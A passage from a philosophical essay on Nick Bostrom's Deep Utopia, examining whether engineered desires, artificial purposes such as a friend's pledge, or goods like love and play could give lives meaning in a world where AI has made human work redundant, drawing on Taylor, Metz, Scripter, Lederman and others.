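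Bostrom also asks why anyone should care whether life is interesting. One of his four hypotheses is that we inherited a taste for novelty because it led our ancestors to learn useful things. People in a solved world wouldn't need that taste and could edit it out, but the origin of a value doesn't determine whether they should keep it. Bostrom compares values that people now hold for their own sake to flywheels, which keep turning after the push has stopped. Many people would say they value their curiosity in this way and wouldn't want to lose it.

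*New Book Summary* reports that autopotency could also make people better at noticing what is interesting. Bostrom writes that with enough aesthetic sensitivity "a duck's beak can fascinate for weeks", and that without it we are like the patrol dogs at the Louvre. The dogs presumably aren't bored, but they miss the paintings. A visitor who altered her brain to see more in a painting would be responding to something already there. Peer's alteration seems different, because he would have been just as thrilled by anything else his exoself picked. There may be more in a table leg than most people suppose, as a woodturner might protest, but it's hard to believe there is enough to keep someone interested through two hundred thousand of them.

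Chace calls Peer's life both profoundly boring and without meaning, but these are separate faults. A nurse who has done the same ward round for forty years may have a working life that is dull but very meaningful. Comparing Peer's two vocations strengthens the case that his life lacks meaning. He was equally absorbed in both, so a subjectivist has to rate them equally. Most people would presumably think better of the years he spent proving theorems, even though he came to mathematics by the same random selection and nobody will ever read his results.

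Repetition alone can't be the problem with Peer's woodwork. Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage in which Bostrom suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, on one's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as a cup drunk a century earlier. The number is one more than Peer's total, which is almost certainly deliberate. Bostrom thinks enjoyment renews itself in a way that interest doesn't. But people drink tea between other activities, while Peer has only his table legs until the exoself finds him something else to do.

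## Would engineered desires be enough, or does a solved world need purposes of another kind?

### Choosing a desire and being able to drop it

Somebody in Bostrom's solved world who gave herself a passion for rolling stones would be better off than the contented Sisyphus in several ways. She would have chosen the desire herself, and she could stop rolling whenever she liked or remove the desire if she regretted it. She could also want something worthier than a stone at the top of a hill, such as the end of a disease. Each of these differences answers an objection to Taylor's case, but most also create a difficulty that Sisyphus never had.

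Since she chose the desire, the gods didn't force it on her. But she can only choose it on the basis of the desires she already has. If she already thinks that climbing mountains is worthwhile, a stronger desire to climb just helps her do what she had reason to do anyway. If nothing appeals to her and any passion will do, her choice is as arbitrary as those of the program that picks Peer's vocations. Even an arbitrary choice may be good enough, since plenty of people take up bowls or bridge when they retire because they need something to do, and some of them end up loving it.

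Being able to stop helps too, because a man who could walk away from the stone and stays with it looks less like an addict. The power to delete the desire is more of a problem. If an exhausted climber turns back a few hundred metres below a summit today, she will still want the summit when she gets home, and that is part of what keeps her going. A utopian climber could stop wanting it and go home content. She could prevent this by locking the desire in place for ten years, but then she would be doing to her future self roughly what the gods did to Sisyphus. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten review, sees a similar problem in Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where no machine would rescue anyone. A climber who fell into a crevasse there might shout that she had changed her mind, and somebody would have to decide in advance whether to rescue her.

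Engineering a desire for something valuable turns out to cause the most trouble. If a person in a solved world wants a disease to end, machines will end it at once and leave her nothing to do. If she wants to end it herself, the machines must leave people ill until she finishes, which she can hardly want if she cares about them. Sisyphus doesn't have this problem because nobody needs his stone moved. An engineered desire in a solved world therefore seems to aim either at a good she would only hinder or at something as useless as moving a stone. A good that required her own participation would avoid both problems.

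### Loving what one cannot improve

Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning makes this problem look serious. He holds, roughly, that a life is more meaningful the more a person uses her reason on what is fundamental to human existence: the good, the true and the beautiful, as in Nelson Mandela's politics and Einstein's physics. He counts feelings as well as thinking as part of reason. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, notes that on Metz's theory a person's own attitude can confer meaning but isn't necessary for it. An engineered desire might therefore add some meaning to a life, but most of it would have to come from elsewhere.

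According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would lack one crucial ingredient on this theory, which requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. If human effort is entirely redundant, nobody's effort produces value.

That last step is a little hasty, because having a replacement doesn't make someone's work meaningless. A surgeon who takes out an appendix tonight has done something valuable even if a colleague would have done it just as well. The solved world is worse for her because the replacement is always better, so her patient runs an extra risk whenever she operates. Small kindnesses may be an exception. Lederman (2025), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, suggests that some of the needs we meet in caring for each other are so minor that the value of helping could outweigh our doing it worse than a robot.

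Bostrom instead points out that in a solved world we could still orient ourselves towards the good by being virtuous people who love and appreciate the good around us, and that we would have better opportunities to do so than we have now. He asks why that isn't enough to make our lives meaningful.

Bostrom's reply is quite plausible. A machine can't love for me, just as it can't enjoy a concert for me. Few people would say that a bedridden old woman's life has lost its meaning because she can no longer do anything for her grandchildren except delight in them. But she probably spent fifty years doing things for her family, and part of what we admire is that she would get up and help if she could. A utopian who has never had the chance to help anyone loves the good only as a spectator. She may be just as ready to help, but nothing will ever test that. Agatonović (2025) would presumably reject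 Bostrom's reply altogether, since he holds that meaning is intrinsically tied to work and that the idea of a solved world fails to account for this.

If the reply succeeds, engineered desires have a legitimate use. Someone who found goodness dull could alter herself until she loved it, and her new love, unlike Sisyphus's, would have a worthy object. It is less clear that the alteration would also make her virtuous, because many philosophers since Aristotle have thought that virtue comes from practice. Either way, she would be more like the gallery visitor who altered her brain to see more in a painting than like the drugged Sisyphus.

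### A purpose from outside

Bostrom's own theory, which he calls meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose, requires something beyond the will but doesn't require results. By his definition, as quoted in a Goodreads review, a purpose is the meaning of a person's life if and only if it is encompassing for her, she has strong reason to embrace it, and the reason derives from "a context of justification that is external to" her "mundane existence".

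An encompassing purpose is presumably one that involves most of a person's life, as a religious vocation does. The last condition excludes purposes that she has reason to pursue only because they suit her tastes or pay her rent. Success isn't part of the definition, and Hammerton confirms that a life can be meaningful on this theory without actively producing good.

The contented Sisyphus fully meets the first condition, since all he does is roll his stone. But his only reason to embrace the task is that he craves it, and that craving is part of his mundane existence. So on Bostrom's account the drug doesn't make his life meaningful. The joyless Sisyphus of *Two Myths of Sisyphus*, who comes to think his punishment just, might do better. If he is right about the punishment, he has a reason to push that doesn't depend on what he wants, and divine justice lies outside his mundane existence.

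A solved world would need reasons of that sort, and they are hard to find. Alexander thinks the best the book can offer is religious or nearly religious ritual, because no robot can fast for us on Yom Kippur. An atheist might instead honour her ancestors. If her hard-working grandmother wanted to be remembered by her descendants, only they can fulfil that wish.

He then doubts whether religion would survive. People with vastly greater intelligence might work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, that source of purpose would disappear, and if one is, going to church might feel like paying taxes. He also asks how someone could atone if she could edit out her own sinfulness. These objections don't apply to every believer, since many would say that certainty about God would deepen their worship. The point about atonement is harder to answer, because the ability to engineer one's desires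 removes the struggle that gave the ritual its purpose. The grandmother's wish is safer because it stays the same whatever her descendants do to their own minds, although remembering her would hardly be enough to give a whole life purpose.

### Climbing Everest for a friend

Bostrom also suggests artificial purpose, a goal that somebody sets up to give someone a reason to make an effort. Hammerton describes AI designing challenges that would use people's enhanced abilities, but a friend could also provide the purpose, as in an example from Astral Codex Ten. A pledges to be sad unless B climbs Everest. If A can't keep the pledge by willpower, she alters her brain so that the sadness is real. Provided the pledge covers only an unaided climb, B can't send a machine or take a helicopter, so he has to climb the mountain himself to make A happy. A agrees because she makes a difference too, by giving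 B a purpose. A reader on Goodreads gives a more alarming version, in which your friend commits herself to being dropped into lava unless you prove a theorem by a deadline without help from AI.

Implanting in B a desire to climb Everest unaided would be simpler, but nothing besides that desire would depend on his reaching the top. Under the pledge, A's happiness depends on it. Even if B hates heights, he would climb because he already wanted his friend to be happy. The pledge may still require somebody to engineer a mind, but that mind would be A's instead of B's.

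Each verdict below is what the theory seems to imply, though its author may not have drawn that conclusion. The verdicts assume that the implanted desire lasts and that nobody else cares whether B climbs. For the pledge, they assume that B cares about A but not about mountains.

| Theory | B has an implanted desire to climb | A's happiness depends on B's climb |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's 1970 view | Meaningful: B wants to climb, and the doing is what counts. He must go on wanting new climbs, or he will be as bored as the Sisyphus who finished his temple. | Meaningful only in part: B's will is engaged in helping A, but the climbing is a chore, and his purpose ends once she is happy. |
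| Hybrid view | Probably some meaning: B is engaged, and a difficult climb is a better object than stone-rolling, though it helps nobody. | Meaningful if the rescue is worthwhile: B cares about A's happiness and his climb secures it. |
| Metz's theory, as Bostrom presents it | Little: B's attitude may add something, but his effort produces no value that anyone else receives. | Doubtful: B's effort produces A's happiness and no machine can replace him, but she was happy before she made the pledge. |
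| Bostrom's account | Not from this alone: B's reason to climb is that he wants to, which is a fact about his mundane existence. | Probably not: A's sadness gives B a reason from outside himself, but still a mundane one, and a single climb is not encompassing. |

The pledge does better than the implant on any theory that requires some good besides B's own satisfaction. Alexander nevertheless calls it "a little gimmicky", understandably. A gave up her happiness only so that B would have something to do, and she refuses to have a machine restore it right away for the same reason.

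One could defend the pair by comparing them to tennis players, who give each other a match that neither could have alone, and nobody calls that a gimmick. But tennis players don't pretend that their shots meet anyone's need. In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) similarly argue that artificially preserving people's jobs would fail to preserve their self-esteem, because people would know that they counted as contributors only thanks to the policy. Yet they recommend play as another source of self-esteem, so they don't seem to object to artificial obstacles as such. B might well be prouder of climbing Everest for fun than of climbing it to end a sadness that A had arranged.

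Alexander prefers a more natural version of the same idea, a sporting competition that one's community cares about, such as the World Cup. Supporters are really disappointed if their team loses, and they didn't take up football to give the players a purpose. He worries that perfect knowledge would spoil sport. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly what she would lift in two years, there would be little point in holding the contest. That is a problem for competitors and spectators, but it matters less to someone who wants to climb a mountain and doesn't care who has climbed it faster.

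### Whether other goods could make up for the loss

Bostrom can accept a few unfavourable verdicts because he argues that other goods might make up for a shortage of meaning. Utopian lives could be full of pleasure and experiences of "heartrending beauty", and could completely engage people's minds and feelings. The Goodreads reader who described the lava pledge had always pictured utopia as playing video games and building enormous structures in space with friends. The reader concludes that the value of such a life would have to come mostly from doing things for their own sake and from the company. The reader accepts this, but admits that pushing Sisyphus's boulder with friends for ever is much less appealing.

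Hammerton objects that Bostrom never defends an account of how to weigh the different goods in a life against each other, and that without one we can't tell whether the compensations would make up for a loss of meaning. Meaning might be like salary, which people will trade for longer holidays, or like a vitamin, which no amount of other food can replace. Engineered desires can make people absorbed and happy, which would be enough if meaning is like salary. If it is like a vitamin, they help only if wanting something is itself a source of meaning, as Taylor believed in 1970.

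Hammerton also complains that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. A review that Robin Hanson quotes in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* says more bluntly that Bostrom surveys all the possible answers and then runs out of time. The fictional setting partly explains this, since a dean interrupts the last lecture, but the defense is still missing.

Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks that work which meets other people's significant needs is good in itself, so its disappearance would be a loss. But he believes that love, friendship and works of art beyond anything we have now would more than compensate. He reminds pessimists how bad most work is, and tells the story of Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who gave up on finding a job that left him time for himself, cycled to Tibet and back, and wrote a post called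 "Lying Flat is Justice". Lederman also thinks it is narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because we would lose the chance to be heroes.

That is a good argument against anyone who would keep a disease going for the sake of the doctors. But it doesn't quite justify Hammerton's weighing, because a doctor could be delighted that the disease was gone and still be right that her own life had lost something no concert could replace.

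Lederman looks for purpose in what the philosopher Bernard Suits called games, "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He prefers to call them "artificial projects", and includes training for a marathon and learning a piece on the piano. These projects need no pledge, and nobody has to be miserable if the person gives up. O'Brien (2025), in *All Play and No Work?*, rejects the idea that we should welcome the automation of all work and retreat to a "utopia of games". The article argues that some work, such as science, philosophy and art, is valuable in itself, and that the mere existence of AI systems that did it more efficiently would undermine its meaning and value, even if people carried on doing it. If so, an engineered love of philosophy would keep a philosopher working but would not restore the value her work used to have.

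Lederman points out that chess has never been more popular, although a computer beat Garry Kasparov decades ago. But chess was always a game, whereas people do research partly to find out what nobody knows, so we can infer little about research from the popularity of chess. Lederman has a better argument about research. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life any worse, because what mattered was the suffering he ended, not being first. However, the example doesn't help the redundant researcher much, because Fleming's discovery still saved people whom the alien hadn't helped.

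### Desires without a history

Scripter asks whether people who lose their jobs to AI can find meaning elsewhere. He sets the far future aside and considers a period in which many people still have work, but his argument also bears on engineered desires. He calls a theory of meaning "thick" if it holds that meaning comes from relations a person has built up over her life. On a "thin" theory that history doesn't matter, and a thin subjectivist looks only at the person's attitudes. What Scripter calls the accessibility problem can arise when a displaced designer agrees that music is a wonderful source of meaning but gets nothing from it, because he has neither the training nor the inclination and can't simply will himself to care.

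In a plastic world, the designer could have his desires engineered overnight, so that he went to bed indifferent to the cello and woke up loving it and able to play. On a thin subjectivist theory, that would be enough to give his life meaning. On a thick one, his new love would add little meaning on the first morning, however strongly he felt it, because it would have no history. False memories of childhood lessons wouldn't help, because what matters is how his life actually went. But Scripter allows for sudden transformations and new identities. If the designer kept up the cello for twenty years, it could become as much a part of him as design had been.

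This counts against Peer, who never keeps a vocation for long, but it surprisingly helps the case for Sisyphus. On the day the gods drug him, he knows stone-rolling only as a punishment. After ten thousand years he has hardly any other history, and if he still welcomes every climb, a thick subjectivist would struggle to deny that it is the project of his life. Scripter doesn't discuss the case, but he mentions that one can combine a thick theory with a requirement that the project be valuable enough, and anybody who wants to exclude Sisyphus will need that requirement. Bostrom may partly sympathize with the emphasis on history, since The Independent quotes him as recommending that we ask about the "optimal trajectory" and not the optimal state.

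Lederman thinks that one real purpose would remain beyond the artificial ones, because no machine can take over the work of becoming oneself. He means slowly acquiring one's own brand of patience or humour, by choice and partly by chance. Autopotency makes this purpose less secure, because somebody who can order a better temper overnight no longer has to work at it, and a machine could probably advise her which temper to order. She would still have to decide whom to become, but that would take far less time than the decades people used to spend forming a character.

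None of this consoles Lederman. He compares his feelings to grief over the loss of the dialects of Val Camonica, an Italian valley where each village had its own words for chestnuts boiled, dried or ground into porridge. The young people are mostly better off and don't want the old life back, yet it is reasonable to grieve for it. Similarly, he thinks a world where work isn't needed could be far better than ours, but he wouldn't know how to be proud of living in it, having been trained to produce knowledge and not merely to acquire it.

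If Lederman were autopotent, he could give himself a passion for learning what machines had already discovered, or he could remove his wish to be needed and put nothing in its place. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and expects that anyone who lived for millions of years would feel very differently about having one. A commenter under Lederman's essay, retired for more than four years, claims to be happy with films, books and video games, without looking for meaning. Removing the wish to be needed would end Lederman's grief. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether the grief is a mistake, and Lederman doesn't think it is.

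He expects the next generation not to have this problem, because they will grow up knowing how to live without work that needs doing. So the people who grew up expecting to be useful would benefit most from an engineered desire. But they won't be able to get one if the reviewer at steve.blog is right that precise brain editing will come much later than the loss of work.
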